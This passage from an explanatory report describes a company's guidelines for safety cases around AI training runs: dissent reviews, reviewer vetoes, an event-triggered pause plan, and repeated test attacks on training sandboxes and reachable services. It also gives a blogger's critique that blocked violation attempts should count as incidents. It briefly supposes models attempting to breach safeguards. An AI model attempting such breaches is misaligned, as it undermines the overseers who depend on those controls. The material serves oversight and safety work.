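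Several of the guidelines resemble the procedure above. According to 卜's article, a colleague outside the safety case author's role writes a dissent identifying weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run, which amounts to an expiry rule triggered by an event. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI wants repeated test attacks on its sandboxes and on every service a model could access during training, such as a store of saved web pages.

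These are a company's own guidelines, which it was still putting into practice. They cover only training, not the safeguards around a deployed customer-service agent.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of known risks, and he would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Counting blocked attempts would also help schedule tests, because it would show how often a layer faces a demand. The count would need careful interpretation, though, since a layer that has failed silently will report no blocked attempts.
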